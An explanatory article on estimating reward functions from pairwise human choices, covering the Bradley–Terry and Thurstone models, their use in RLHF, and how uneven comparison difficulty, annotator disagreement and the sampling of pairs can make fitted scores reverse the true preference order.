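# Learning reward functions from pairwise human choices: when the estimates reverse the true preference order

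## How a reward function is estimated from choices between pairs

Reward learning from pairwise choices estimates how much people value things from which of two options they pick. The options might be two meals, two gambles, two clips of a moving robot, or two answers from a chatbot. From many such choices, a statistical procedure gives each option a number, its estimated utility, which is higher for options that people prefer. If developers then train an AI system to produce whatever scores highest, these estimates serve as the system's reward function, and the trained network that computes them is called the reward model. The people who make the choices are called annotators.

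The procedure is much older than its use in AI. Psychologists used it to scale handwriting and children's drawings in the 1920s, and food scientists adopted it for taste tests in the 1950s. Its standard versions assume that how often people choose one option over another depends only on the difference in utility between the two. When other things also affect the choice, the estimate can rank a worse option above a better one.

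### Why people compare and do not score

Comparisons give more accurate estimates than scores when the noise in the comparisons is low enough. Each comparison yields only one bit, whereas a rating on a 100-point scale can take 100 values, as *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) points out. Anyone can also turn scores into comparisons by sorting them, but scores can still do worse if people score more erratically than they compare. In experiments on a variety of tasks, the noise per answer was often significantly higher in the scores.

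One problem with ratings is that people use the same scale differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert judgments of aesthetic quality, annotators' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and their share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%. Pairwise judging modestly improved agreement, with rank correlations between single annotators and the group consensus running from 0.777 to 0.923, compared with 0.714 to 0.870 under scoring. Annotators' habits still differed in the pairwise task, where some never declared a tie and one did so in about a quarter of cases. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) likewise found that its eight participants worked faster and agreed more when they compared captions than when they rated them. In *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley (1982) draws on his work on food to give another reason for comparing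 tastes and smells in pairs, which is that judging is easier and the senses tire less when there are only a few samples.

Comparisons can also help the learning algorithm for reasons unrelated to human error. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained some simulated robots on comparisons and others on exact scores that a program computed from the task's own reward. Comparisons still worked much better, probably because the rewards varied so widely in size that the scores were hard to fit. In Atari games, where the researchers had clipped the rewards to little more than their sign, neither kind of data worked consistently better.

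### From choice frequencies to numbers

The psychologist Louis Thurstone started from the observation that people are inconsistent. Shown the same two handwriting specimens on different days, a judge will sometimes prefer one and sometimes the other. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), therefore treated the impression that a specimen makes as a quantity that fluctuates around a typical value, following a normal (bell-shaped) curve. The judge prefers whichever specimen makes the better impression at that moment. If two specimens have typical values far apart, the fluctuations rarely reverse their order; if the values are close, reversals are common. The frequency of choice thus carries information about distance:

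S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ × √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

Here S₁ and S₂ are the typical values, and σ₁ and σ₂ measure how much each impression fluctuates. The correlation r is positive when, for instance, a generous mood raises both impressions. x₁₂ is the observed choice rate converted into standard deviations of a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Thurstone knew that impressions of an ambiguous specimen would fluctuate more than impressions of a clear one, and his full equation allows for this. But the arithmetic was nearly prohibitive by hand, so he offered a series of simplifications. The simplest, his Case V, sets every σ to the same value and r to zero, which leaves S₁ − S₂ = 1.414 × x₁₂. He recommended it only for rather coarse work.

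In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry reached almost the same place by another route. (The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had proposed their formula in 1929, for chess.) They gave each option a positive "worth" π and supposed that a beats b with probability π(a) / (π(a) + π(b)). An option with three times the worth of its rival wins three times out of four. If u(a) stands for the logarithm of π(a), the formula becomes

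P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(a) − u(b)))

In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of choosing a over b is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, of the utility of a minus the utility of b. The utility difference therefore equals the log-odds of the choice rate p, which is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). Agresti (1992) presents the model in this form and gives wine-tasters comparing brands of chardonnay as an example. If 73% of tasters choose wine a over wine b, the odds are 0.73/0.27, or about 2.7 to 1. The logarithm of 2.7 is about 1, so the utility difference is about 1. A choice rate of 88% gives odds of 7.3 to 1 and a utility difference of about 2.

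| Share choosing a | Odds | Bradley–Terry gap | Thurstone gap (Case V) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 73% | 2.7 to 1 | 1.0 | 0.87 |
| 88% | 7.3 to 1 | 2.0 | 1.66 |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 2.9 | 2.33 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.6 | 3.29 |

The two gap columns use different units, but their values grow in nearly the same proportion, and Bradley reports that the models give very similar results in practice. Both models make predictions that data can contradict. For example, if a beats b 73% of the time and b beats c 73% of the time, each gap is about 1 under Bradley–Terry. The gap between a and c is then about 2, so a should beat c about 88% of the time.

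With more than two options, the estimates have to fit all the observed choices at once. The usual method is maximum likelihood, which picks the utilities that make the recorded choices most probable. Taking logarithms turns the product of the probabilities into a sum:

log-likelihood = Σ log [ 1 / (1 + e^−(u(chosen) − u(rejected))) ]

with one term for every recorded choice. A choice that agrees with an estimated gap of 2 contributes −0.13 to the sum, and a choice that goes against it contributes −2.13. The fit therefore pays heavily for confident mistakes, and it settles where no shift in the utilities would raise the total.

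Bradley works through a taste test of four versions of one product, with 372 comparisons. Version 2 beat version 1 in 112 of 140 trials. The fitted worths, scaled to add up to 1, were 0.108, 0.519, 0.229 and 0.143 for versions 1 to 4. Version 1 had more wins (66) than version 3 (56) or version 4 (45), but it came last because it was in more than twice as many comparisons as either and lost most of them. At the fitted values, each version's expected number of wins equals its actual number, apart from rounding. Nobody compared versions 3 and 4 with each other, but the fitted worths imply that version 3 would beat version 4 about 62% of the time. Such an inference is valid only if a chain of comparisons links every option to every other and the model is true. A statistical test gave no reason to doubt the model here. In Bradley's experience with foods and consumer goods, the model usually fitted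 well, and where it did not, one or more of the products often had some characteristic that the others lacked.

### What the choices cannot determine

The formula uses only the difference between two utilities, so utilities of 3 and 2 predict exactly the same choices as 103 and 102. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) notes that the zero point of the utility scale is not identifiable in this sense. Because annotators compare chatbot answers to the same question, adding a different constant to the scores for each question would also leave every prediction unchanged. A score of 5 for an answer about cooking and a score of 2 for an answer about tax law therefore do not show that the cooking answer is better. *From Approximation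 to Emergence* (2026) accordingly advises checking a reward model by how well it predicts new choices and how the trained system behaves, rather than reading its raw score as an absolute utility.

The unit of the utility scale comes from the noise in people's choices. Following Thurstone, one can derive the Bradley–Terry model by adding a random disturbance to each option's utility and assuming the person chooses the option with the higher total. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) gives the required distribution for the disturbance as the Gumbel, which resembles a slightly lopsided normal curve. If s is the spread of the disturbance, the probability of choosing a over b is the logistic function of (u(a) − u(b))/s. A gap of 1 with s = 1 and a gap of 10 with s = 10 both produce a choice rate of 73%, so no number of choices between the two options can distinguish these cases.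 The spread s is called the noise scale, and its inverse, which many papers write as beta, is called the rationality parameter. Since only the ratio of gap to noise can be estimated from the choices, the usual practice is to set s to 1 and measure every utility in units of noise. Thurstone similarly used the fluctuation of one specimen as his unit of measurement.

This convention preserves the order of the utilities if the noise scale is the same for every pair, because it divides them all by the same positive number. If the noise scale differs between pairs, the utility differences estimated from those pairs are in different units.

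### From comparisons to a trained AI system

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has three steps: collect choices between pairs, fit a reward model to them, and train a system by trial and error to score highly on the reward model. Its modern form goes back to Christiano and colleagues, who showed people pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game. A neural network learned to assign rewards whose totals over each clip predicted the choices, using the Bradley–Terry formula, while the robot or player learned to maximise those rewards. With 900 comparisons, collected in less than an hour, a one-legged robot learned to do backflips, though nobody had written a reward function for them. Language models are trained in the same steps, with answers in place of clips and a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. *Which Pairs to Compare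 for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) describes a common variant, direct preference optimization, which trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert says that almost everyone who trains on human preferences in 2026 still uses pairwise choices, reduced to "chosen" and "rejected" for the Bradley–Terry formula.

RLHF is now only one part of such training. The *RLHF Book*, a textbook, places it beside training on example answers and training on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics. RLHF remains the main tool where no program can check the answer. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) lists "preference selection" first among the ways paid crowd workers help improve its models. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger,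 whose main training signal was a Bradley–Terry reward model. Annotators ranked pairs of replies by how engaging they were, and the developers filtered the pairs by differences in length and number of emojis so that the reward model would not learn to favour such surface features.

Practitioners have always treated the formula as an approximation. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, however large the difference in reward, which caps the predicted rate of choosing the higher-reward option at 95%. Lambert calls the model "a useful approximation, not a law of nature" in *Lecture 2*.

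### Inversions and errors of size

Suppose that the true utilities of options a and b are 1 and 3. Estimates of 1 and 1.5 contain an error of size. They shrink the gap from 2 to 0.5, which lowers the predicted probability that a person chooses b from 88% to 62%, but a system that picks the higher-scoring option still correctly picks b. Estimates of 2 and 1.5 contain an inversion, meaning that they rank a above b although b has the higher true utility, so the same system wrongly picks a.

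Errors in the size of estimated rewards can reverse preferences involving gambles, even when the estimate ranks the individual outcomes correctly. Suppose three outcomes have true utilities of 10, 4 and 0. A coin flip between the best and the worst is worth 5 on average, which is more than the middle outcome. An estimate of 10, 6 and 0 keeps the outcomes in order but puts the middle one above the coin flip. Reinforcement learning maximises average reward, so a trained system faces such trade-offs whenever its actions have uncertain results.

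Chance can also reverse the estimated order of two options. If people choose the better option 55% of the time, the worse one will be chosen more often in about three in ten samples of 25 choices, and in fewer than one in a thousand samples of 1,000. However, more data does not correct a misspecified model, meaning one whose assumptions the data do not satisfy for any parameter values. The fit then converges on the closest match the model allows, which can have the wrong order. Which match is closest depends on how often each pair appears in the data.

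### Knowing the true order

A researcher who wants to show that an estimate has reversed a preference needs to know the true order from something other than the choices being tested. One way is to set the payoffs. If an experimenter offers a sure $6 or a sure $5, they can assume the $6 is better, whichever the participant picks. Another way is to set the chance of a reward and let participants learn it by experience. For example, one symbol might pay out 80% of the time and another might pay the same amount 40% of the time. Both methods assume that participants want what the experimenter pays them. They are weaker when the gamble with the higher average payoff is also riskier, because a cautious person may truly prefer the safer one.

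In a simulation, the true preference order is known because the researcher sets the utilities. The researcher generates artificial choices from them by some rule and compares the fitted order with the true one. Christiano and colleagues did this with a program that always preferred the clip with the higher score in the underlying task, and *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) used game scores as the "true" reward in the same way. A simulation can prove that a given choice rule leads to inversions, but only experiments with people can settle whether they follow that rule.

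A programmed reward does not always match what people want. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty for large motor forces from their robot tasks because a person watching a clip cannot see those forces. Human choices trained a four-legged robot called Ant better than simulated choices did, apparently because the instructions asked people to favour clips in which it stood upright. Outside such controlled settings, there is no separate record of utility to check the estimated reward against, and people may not have a stable preference to recover.

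### What else affects a choice

The comparison context is everything besides the two options' utilities that affects the choice. Its main parts are these:

- Some pairs are harder to compare than others, so the same difference in utility can produce a near-unanimous choice in one pair and a near-even split in another.
- Earlier pairings matter, because people who learn the value of an option by experience judge it partly against whatever they met beside it.
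- Other options on display can change which of two a person prefers, even when nobody chooses the additional ones.
- The form of the question can change the answer, as when people choose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected.
- Annotators differ in what they want and in what they know: in a small pork tasting from Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper, one judge's choices put last the pig diet that the other's put first.

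A reward model usually receives the two options and the label, but little or none of the other information that affected the choice. The information it doesn't receive is called hidden context.

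## When some pairs are harder to compare than others

The Bradley–Terry model uses the same noise scale for every pair. If some pairs are harder to compare than others, each pair needs a noise scale of its own, written s(a,b), and the probability of choosing a over b becomes

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u(a) − u(b))/s(a,b)))

The log-odds of the choice rate then equal the utility gap divided by s(a,b). A Bradley–Terry fit treats the log-odds as the utility gap, so it understates the gaps in hard pairs relative to those in easy ones.

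### Inversion through a common standard

Suppose that people never compare a and b with each other, but compare each of them with a third option, c. A food company does this when it tests several new recipes against its current one. Suppose also that a and b are both better than c, and that b is better than a. With the score of c fixed at 0, the Bradley–Terry scores of the other two are their log-odds against c:

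fitted score of a = (u(a) − u(c)) / s(a,c)

fitted score of b = (u(b) − u(c)) / s(b,c)

The fit ranks a above b, which is an inversion, when a has the larger score. Rearranging gives the condition

s(b,c) / s(a,c) > (u(b) − u(c)) / (u(a) − u(c))

The left side is the noise in comparing b with c divided by the noise in comparing a with c. The right side is b's true lead over c divided by a's true lead over c. In the following example, the noise ratio is 3 and the ratio of the leads is 1.5, so the fit reverses the true order of a and b.

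| Option | True utility | Noise scale against c | Share choosing it over c | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0.5 | 88% | 2 |
| b | 1.5 | 1.5 | 73% | 1 |
| c | 0 | | | 0 |

Collecting more choices of the same kind does not help, because the choice rates settle at 88% and 73%. A direct choice between a and b would still favour b. Its log-odds are 0.5/s(a,b), which is positive however noisy the pair is. If s(a,b) is 1, for example, 62% of people choose b, whereas the fitted scores predict 27%. (This relies on symmetric noise, since skewed noise can make even the majority wrong. Adding direct comparisons of a and b to the data would also change the fit, by an amount that depends on how many there are.)

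Whether the estimates invert a and b depends heavily on the position of the standard, c. If a and b have utilities of 10 and 10.5 and c has a utility of 0, the ratio of their leads over c is 1.05, and b falls behind a if its comparison with c is just over 5% noisier than a's. If c is only slightly worse than a, the ratio is large and an inversion needs a much bigger difference in noise. If c lies between a and b, there is no inversion, because most people choose b over c and c over a.

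When the standard c is better than both options, difficulty has the opposite effect. Noise pulls every choice rate towards 50%, which lowers the rate for an option that usually beats c and raises it for one that usually loses. The worse option can therefore rank above the better one if it is harder to compare with c.

*Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) uses as an example a lottery experiment by Soltani, De Martino and Camerer that produced both effects. The experimenters adjusted a high-risk and a low-risk lottery for each of 21 students until the student was about equally likely to choose either. They then offered slightly altered versions of the two against other lotteries. One of these was plainly better than the low-risk lottery. Students chose it over the low-risk lottery 95% of the time but over the high-risk lottery only 78% of the time, which makes the high-risk lottery look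 better. Another was plainly worse than the low-risk lottery. Students chose the low-risk lottery over it 96% of the time but chose the high-risk lottery over it only 67% of the time, which makes the low-risk lottery look better. The two comparisons give opposite orders for a pair of lotteries that the students valued about equally.

### Three versions of transitivity

Preferences are transitive if someone who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. Choice rates allow looser and stricter versions of this rule, known as weak, moderate and strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose that people choose x over y 60% of the time and y over z 80% of the time. The versions differ in how often people must then choose x over z:

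| Version | Required rate for x over z | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | At least 50% | At least 50% |
| Moderate | More than the smaller of the two rates, unless all three are equal | More than 60% |
| Strong | More than the larger of the two rates | More than 80% |

The Bradley–Terry model always satisfies strong transitivity, because the gap between x and z is the sum of the other two gaps and so is larger than either. Strong transitivity also rules out the inversion described above, where b beats a 62% of the time and a beats c 88% of the time. Under strong transitivity, b would have to beat c more than 88% of the time, but it wins only 73%.

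Weak transitivity permits the inversion. Moderate transitivity permits it only if b's majority over a is narrower than b's majority over c, as it is here (62% compared with 73%). If 80% of people chose b over a and 73% still chose b over c, moderate transitivity would guarantee that a does worse than b against c.

Strong transitivity fails in some everyday cases. He and Natenzon retell an example, attributed to the statistician L. J. Savage, in which a child cannot decide between a bicycle and a pony. The shop owner brings out a second bicycle, identical except for a bell. The child would always choose the bicycle with the bell over the plain one, so strong transitivity implies that the child must also always choose the bicycle with the bell over the pony. But the child still hesitates, because a bell matters little to the choice between a bicycle and a pony.

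Tversky and Russo found the same pattern in 1969 in a task with a correct answer. They asked prison inmates in Michigan which of two rectangles had the larger area. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others, which were equal in area. The inmates correctly picked it 85% of the time over the rectangle with a similar shape, but only 67% of the time over the one with a different shape. The log-odds are 1.73 and 0.71, so the noise scale was about 2.4 times as large for the pair with different shapes. A Bradley–Terry model fit to these two rates would predict that people pick the differently shaped rectangle over the other smaller one 74% of the time, but the actual rate was 50%.

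He and Natenzon also describe a complete a, b, c pattern from an experiment on mate choice in túngara frogs. Females chose between recorded male calls that differed in speed and in another attractive quality. They chose call B over call A in 63% of trials, A over C in 84%, and B over C in 69%. Fitted only to the comparisons with C, the Bradley–Terry model gives A a score of 1.66 and B a score of 0.80, although females chose B more often when the two were compared directly. There is no independent measure of which call is better, so calling this an inversion depends on taking the 63% as evidence that B is better.

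A review that He and Natenzon quote concluded that people's choices often satisfy weak and moderate transitivity but frequently violate strong transitivity. Moral choices also provide evidence for weak transitivity. *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment* reports that the choices of all 28 people tested were consistent with a single transitive preference plus noise, but the model performed poorly when the researchers put tighter bounds on the error rates.

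### Difficulty as a distance

Rectangles of similar shape and bicycles that differ only in a bell are easy to compare because they are alike. The moderate utility model, which the psychologist Henry Halff proposed in 1976, builds this in by treating difficulty as a distance between the options:

P(x over y) = F( (u(x) − u(y)) / d(x,y) )

F is any symmetric increasing function, such as the logistic, and d is a metric. This means that d is the same in both directions, is zero only between an option and itself, and satisfies the triangle inequality, d(x,z) ≤ d(x,y) + d(y,z). When F is logistic, this is the formula at the start of this section with the triangle inequality added.

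Moderate transitivity follows from the triangle inequality. Suppose x is better than y by g₁ at distance d₁, and y is better than z by g₂ at distance d₂. The gap between x and z is g₁ + g₂ and their distance is at most d₁ + d₂, so their ratio of gap to distance is at least (g₁ + g₂)/(d₁ + d₂). This bound is a weighted average of g₁/d₁ and g₂/d₂, so it is at least the smaller of the two. He and Natenzon also proved the converse, that if the choice rates for a finite set of options are moderately transitive, some utilities and some distance reproduce them exactly.

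In the a, b, c example, the triangle inequality puts s(a,b) between 1 and 2, so between 56% and 62% of people would choose b in a direct comparison. Without the inequality, s(a,b) could be anything, and the majority for b could be any size. The model without this inequality is called weak utility and corresponds to weak transitivity. Under this model, people could choose x over y and y over z 95% of the time each, but x over z only 51% of the time. The moderate model excludes such cases, and it excludes more as the number of options grows. It allows two-thirds of the rankings of choice rates that weak transitivity allows when there are three options, and less than one-seventeenth when there are five.

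Thurstone's full 1927 equation was already a moderate utility model. The square root in it is the standard deviation of the difference between two impressions. This standard deviation behaves as a distance and is small when the impressions rise and fall together. His Case V, like the Bradley–Terry model, makes this distance the same for every pair.

### Difficulty as the size of the trade-offs

The moderate utility model does not specify which pairs are far apart. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, propose that a comparison is hard to the extent that it involves trade-offs, meaning advantages on some features that a person has to weigh against disadvantages on others. People may be unsure how much each feature matters, and even when they know, the adding up is difficult. For options with several features, the ease of a comparison depends on the ratio

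|sum of the differences in value, feature by feature| / sum of their absolute sizes

The ratio is 1 if one option is at least as good as the other on every feature, and near 0 if large advantages and disadvantages almost cancel out. For lotteries, the denominator adds up the differences between the two options' worst outcomes, their next-worst outcomes, and so on up to their best. For delayed payments, it adds up the differences between the total amounts the two options have paid by each date.

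Three phone plans from the paper show how this can lead to an inversion. Take a customer who uses 12 gigabytes (GB) a month:

| Plan | Monthly fee | Price per GB | Total cost | Saving over c | Ratio | Predicted share choosing it over c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | $11.00 | $3.45 | $52.40 | $11.95 | 0.99 | 91% |
| b | $32.00 | $1.60 | $51.20 | $13.15 | 0.24 | 69% |
| c | $10.95 | $4.45 | $64.35 | | | |

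Plan b is the cheapest. But to see that it costs less than c, the customer has to weigh $21.05 more in fees against $34.20 less for data, whereas plan a saves $12 on data compared with c for an extra five cents. The predicted shares come from the formula 0.91 − 0.41 × (1 − ratio)^2.36, whose constants Shubatt and Yang fitted to people's choices between phone plans. A Bradley–Terry fit to these shares gives plan a a score of 2.3 and plan b a score of 0.8, so it predicts that people would choose a over b 82% of the time. But the same formula predicts that 53% would choose b if they compared the two directly.

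Chatbot answers could differ in the same way. An answer that corrects one mistake in a standard answer is easy to recognise as better. A complete rewrite may be better still, but a reader has to weigh its clearer explanation against, say, the loss of an example.

### How inconsistency rises with difficulty

Shubatt and Yang tested their measure by asking people to make the same choice twice. In the October 2026 version of the paper, participants recruited online each made 50 choices, with a chance of real payment, and saw 10 of the problems a second time. The data cover more than 66,000 decisions on 662 problems about phone plans and 1,097 about delayed payments. For lotteries, they used existing data on nearly 10,000 problems.

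| Type of choice | Inconsistent choices, easiest problems | Inconsistent choices, hardest problems |
|---|---|---|
| Phone plans | About 5% | More than 20% |
| Delayed payments | About 5% | About 20% |
| Lotteries | 16% | Nearly 30% |

If a person's two choices are independent, an inconsistency rate of 5% means choosing one option about 97% of the time, and a rate of 20% means about 89%. People also took longer on harder problems and were less sure of their answers to them.

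The phone-plan results are the most informative, because the experimenters set the true values. Participants chose for a hypothetical customer whose data use they knew, and earned more if they picked the cheaper plan. A straight line fitted to the error rates falls from 32% at a ratio of 0 to 6% at a ratio of 1. The slope stays the same when the analysis controls for the difference in cost, so similar costs alone don't explain why some problems were harder. A logistic model that used only the true difference in cost, as the Bradley–Terry model does, explained 0.1% of the variation in choice rates between these problems. The trade-off model explained 32% with two parameters and 36% with three.

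For lotteries and delayed payments, the researchers had to estimate the true values from the choices themselves, so their controls for closeness in value are less reliable. The pattern still appeared when they estimated values using several theories of preference. They caution that uneven noise can confound attempts to infer how strong a preference is from how often people choose an option.

Enke and Shubatt (2023), in *Quantifying Lottery Choice Complexity*, compared difficulty directly with closeness to indifference, the only source of inconsistency in the Bradley–Terry model. They first asked 1,148 people which of two or more lotteries had the highest average payout. This question has a correct answer, and people got it wrong 27% of the time on average. The best predictor of errors was how much the lotteries' outcomes differed beyond the difference in their averages, which is closely related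 to Shubatt and Yang's measure of trade-offs. Enke and Shubatt combined this and a few other features into a complexity index and applied it to a million ordinary choices between lotteries, across about 11,000 problems.

The index explained between 1.8 and 12.4 times as much of the variation in inconsistency and other signs of error as closeness to indifference did. The rate of inconsistent choices rose by more than 33 percentage points from the simplest problems to the most complex. The comparison slightly favours complexity because the index includes the difference in average payout, though with a small weight. The estimate of closeness to indifference is also reliable only if prospect theory, a standard psychological account of risky choice, is roughly right. Most of the choices come from the same data that Shubatt and Yang used for lotteries, so the two papers are not independent evidence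 on this point.

Enke and Shubatt also show how uneven noise can look like a risk preference. Suppose people care only about average payouts but find lotteries with more widely spread outcomes harder to evaluate. If a lottery is worth more than the sure amount offered beside it, a wider spread lowers the share of people who choose the lottery towards 50%, so people appear to dislike risk. If the lottery is worth less, a wider spread raises that share towards 50%, so people appear to like risk. Letting the noise in a logistic model vary with complexity improved its fit by 14%, more than all the components of prospect theory combined.

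### Difficulty or disagreement

Many tests of transitivity pool the choices of different people, and disagreement between people can produce the same patterns as difficulty. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, gives an example from an experiment in which 31 people chose between snacks. KitKat beat M&M's 84% of the time and Fruit Snacks 61% of the time, while M&M's beat Fruit Snacks 58% of the time. With KitKat as the common standard, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks Fruit Snacks above M&M's, against the direct majority. Perhaps two chocolate snacks are easier to compare with each other than with a fruit one. But the same rates would arise if nobody found any comparison hard and people simply had different, fixed rankings:

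| Share of people | Favourite | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | KitKat | M&M's | Fruit Snacks |
| 23% | Fruit Snacks | KitKat | M&M's |
| 16% | Fruit Snacks | M&M's | KitKat |
| 3% | KitKat | Fruit Snacks | M&M's |

Si tested both explanations on the snack data and on 192,000 judgments of which of two distorted images looked more like the original. The pooled choice rates violated strong transitivity in 42% of all sets of three snacks, moderate transitivity in 11% and weak transitivity in 4%. For images, the figures were 30%, 3% and 1%. Moderate transitivity was violated much less often than strong transitivity, which on its own suggests that difficulty behaves much like a distance. But a mixture of people who each satisfy strong transitivity could account for every set of three snacks and for 99.9% of the sets of images. The mixture explanation is also more restrictive, as it fits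 67% of randomly generated choice rates for three options, compared with 75% for weak utility.

Some of the violations are probably due to chance. With 31 people, a choice rate near 50% has a standard error of about nine percentage points. The test also has a more serious limitation. For up to five options, a mixed population whose members satisfy strong transitivity can produce exactly the same pooled rates as one whose members satisfy only moderate transitivity. Si examined sets of three, four and five options, so the test could not have detected distance-like difficulty in addition to disagreement, only more irregular patterns. For example, no mixture of people with distance-like difficulty can produce pooled rates in which x beats y 90% of the time and y beats z 90% of the time, but x beats z only 60% of the time.

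The frog data have the same ambiguity, because a population of females with different fixed tastes could have produced all three rates. To separate the explanations, researchers need repeated choices by the same individual or a task with a correct answer. For the snacks, repeated choices suggest that participants disagreed with each other. In a separate task, participants said ten times whether they preferred each snack to a 3 Musketeers bar, and 26 of the 31 gave the same answer all ten times for both Fruit Snacks and M&M's. Of those 26, nine preferred Fruit Snacks but not M&M's to the bar, and six preferred M&M's but not Fruit Snacks. Differences in taste cannot explain the phone plan results, because each problem had a correct answer and the same person switched more often when the trade-offs were larger.

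## How the choice of pairs changes the fitted ranking

In the example of options a, b and c, the fit ranked a above the better option, b, because the data contained only comparisons with c. Adding direct comparisons of a and b can restore the true order, but only if there are enough of them.

### The closest Bradley–Terry model

Pukdee and colleagues proved what the fit converges to as the data grow. Suppose people choose x over y with probability p, and the model predicts q. The mismatch for this pair is

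D(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. Maximum likelihood picks the scores that minimise

Σ n(x,y) × D(true rate of x over y, predicted rate of x over y)

where n(x,y) is the number of times annotators compared x and y. The fit is therefore the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true choice rates, and each pair counts in proportion to how often it appears in the data.

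If people's choices follow the model, one set of scores makes every mismatch zero, so those scores minimise the sum whatever the weights are. The choice of pairs then affects only the precision of the estimates. If people's choices don't follow the model, some mismatch always remains, and changing the weights can change the order of the scores.

Pukdee and colleagues checked the theorem with artificial choices among 16 items. They built two sets of choice rates with the same best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores, but a Bradley–Terry model could match only one of the sets exactly. After 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores were near the best-fitting scores for both sets. The predicted choice rates were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points for the set the model could match and 6.6 points for the other.

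### Adding direct comparisons to the example

In the example, people choose a over c 88% of the time and b over c 73% of the time. If s(a,b) is 1, they choose b over a 62% of the time.

To find the fitted scores r, take the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to the score of each option x:

Σ n(x,y) × [observed rate of x over y − σ(r(x) − r(y))]

Here the sum runs over x's opponents, and σ is the logistic function. At the maximum the slope is zero, so each option's predicted wins equal its observed wins. With the score of c fixed at 0 and equal numbers of comparisons for all three pairs, this gives two equations:

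σ(r(a)) + σ(r(a) − r(b)) = 0.88 + 0.38 = 1.26

σ(r(b)) + σ(r(b) − r(a)) = 0.73 + 0.62 = 1.35

The solution is about 1.35 for a and 1.50 for b, which is the correct order. The fit gets there by misstating all three choice rates:

| Choice | True rate | Fit to comparisons with c only | Fit to all pairs equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over c | 88% | 88% | 79% |
| b over c | 73% | 73% | 82% |
| b over a | 62% | 27% | 54% |

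Now suppose there are w comparisons of a with b for every comparison of a with c, and for every comparison of b with c. Since a and b meet c equally often, whichever of them has more wins in total gets the higher score. The fit ranks a above b when

0.8808 + 0.3775w > 0.7311 + 0.6225w

which means that w is less than 0.1497/0.2450, or about 0.61. People's preferences are the same in every row of the following table, but the ranking changes:

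| Comparisons of a with b, per 100 of each other pair | Score of a | Score of b |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 1.46 | 1.39 |
| 100 | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| 300 | 1.26 | 1.61 |

Equal sampling does not always give the right order. It does here only because b wins more than 57.5% of its direct comparisons with a. If a and b were harder to compare, with s(a,b) equal to 2, b would win only 56% of those comparisons, and a would stay ahead of b.

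### The Borda order

When annotators compare all pairs equally often, the fitted order is the order of the options' average win rates. This average is the Borda count, named after the eighteenth-century scholar Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed it as a voting rule. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* gives a short proof. Treat a comparison of an option with itself as half a win, and write the condition on wins as

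Borda count of x = average of σ(r(x) − r(y)) over all options y

The right side depends on x only through r(x) and increases with r(x), so an option with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. Zermelo had this equation in 1929, and several later authors rediscovered it. They assumed that the Bradley–Terry model was true, but the proof does not need that assumption.

A similar result holds if some options appear in the data more often than others, as long as the pairing is random. The Borda count is then an average over opponents, weighted by how often each appears, so the order of two options can depend on how often a third one appears.

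A small change in how often each answer is sampled can reverse the fitted ranking. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three answers, x, y and z. Half of the annotators give them utilities of 6, 1 and 4, and the other half 3, 9 and 4, so no single Bradley–Terry model fits the pooled choices. The average utility is 5 for y and 4.5 for x. In direct comparisons, y beats x 50.2% of the time, but x beats z 57% of the time and y beats z only 52% of the time. If z makes up 2% of the sampled answers and x and y share the rest equally, the fitted model correctly ranks y above x, but if z makes up 4%, it ranks x above y.

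Shirali and colleagues found the same sensitivity in preferences estimated from a survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. Moving a fifth of the sampling weight between the four possible answers changed which answer had the highest Borda count.

### Near-duplicate options

If someone adds an exact copy of c to the a, b, c example and annotators compare all six pairs equally often, a and b are each compared with c or its copy twice as often as with each other. This has the same effect on their scores as halving the number of direct comparisons between them, so a again scores higher than b, 1.46 to 1.39. The copy is worse than both a and b and adds no information about people's preferences.

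Near-duplicates are common in training data for chatbots, because a language model asked the same question many times often gives the same answer in different words. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) proposed that adding a near-duplicate should leave all existing scores nearly unchanged and give the two similar options nearly the same score. They proved that the standard fit lacks this property, even with the usual penalty on large scores.

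In another demonstration, an OpenAI model wrote descriptions of Paris and simulated three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. A reward model trained on the original data scored descriptions about romance highest on average. After the researchers added near-duplicates, descriptions about art scored highest. The researchers used simulated annotators and created the imbalance deliberately, so the demonstration does not show how often this happens in practice.

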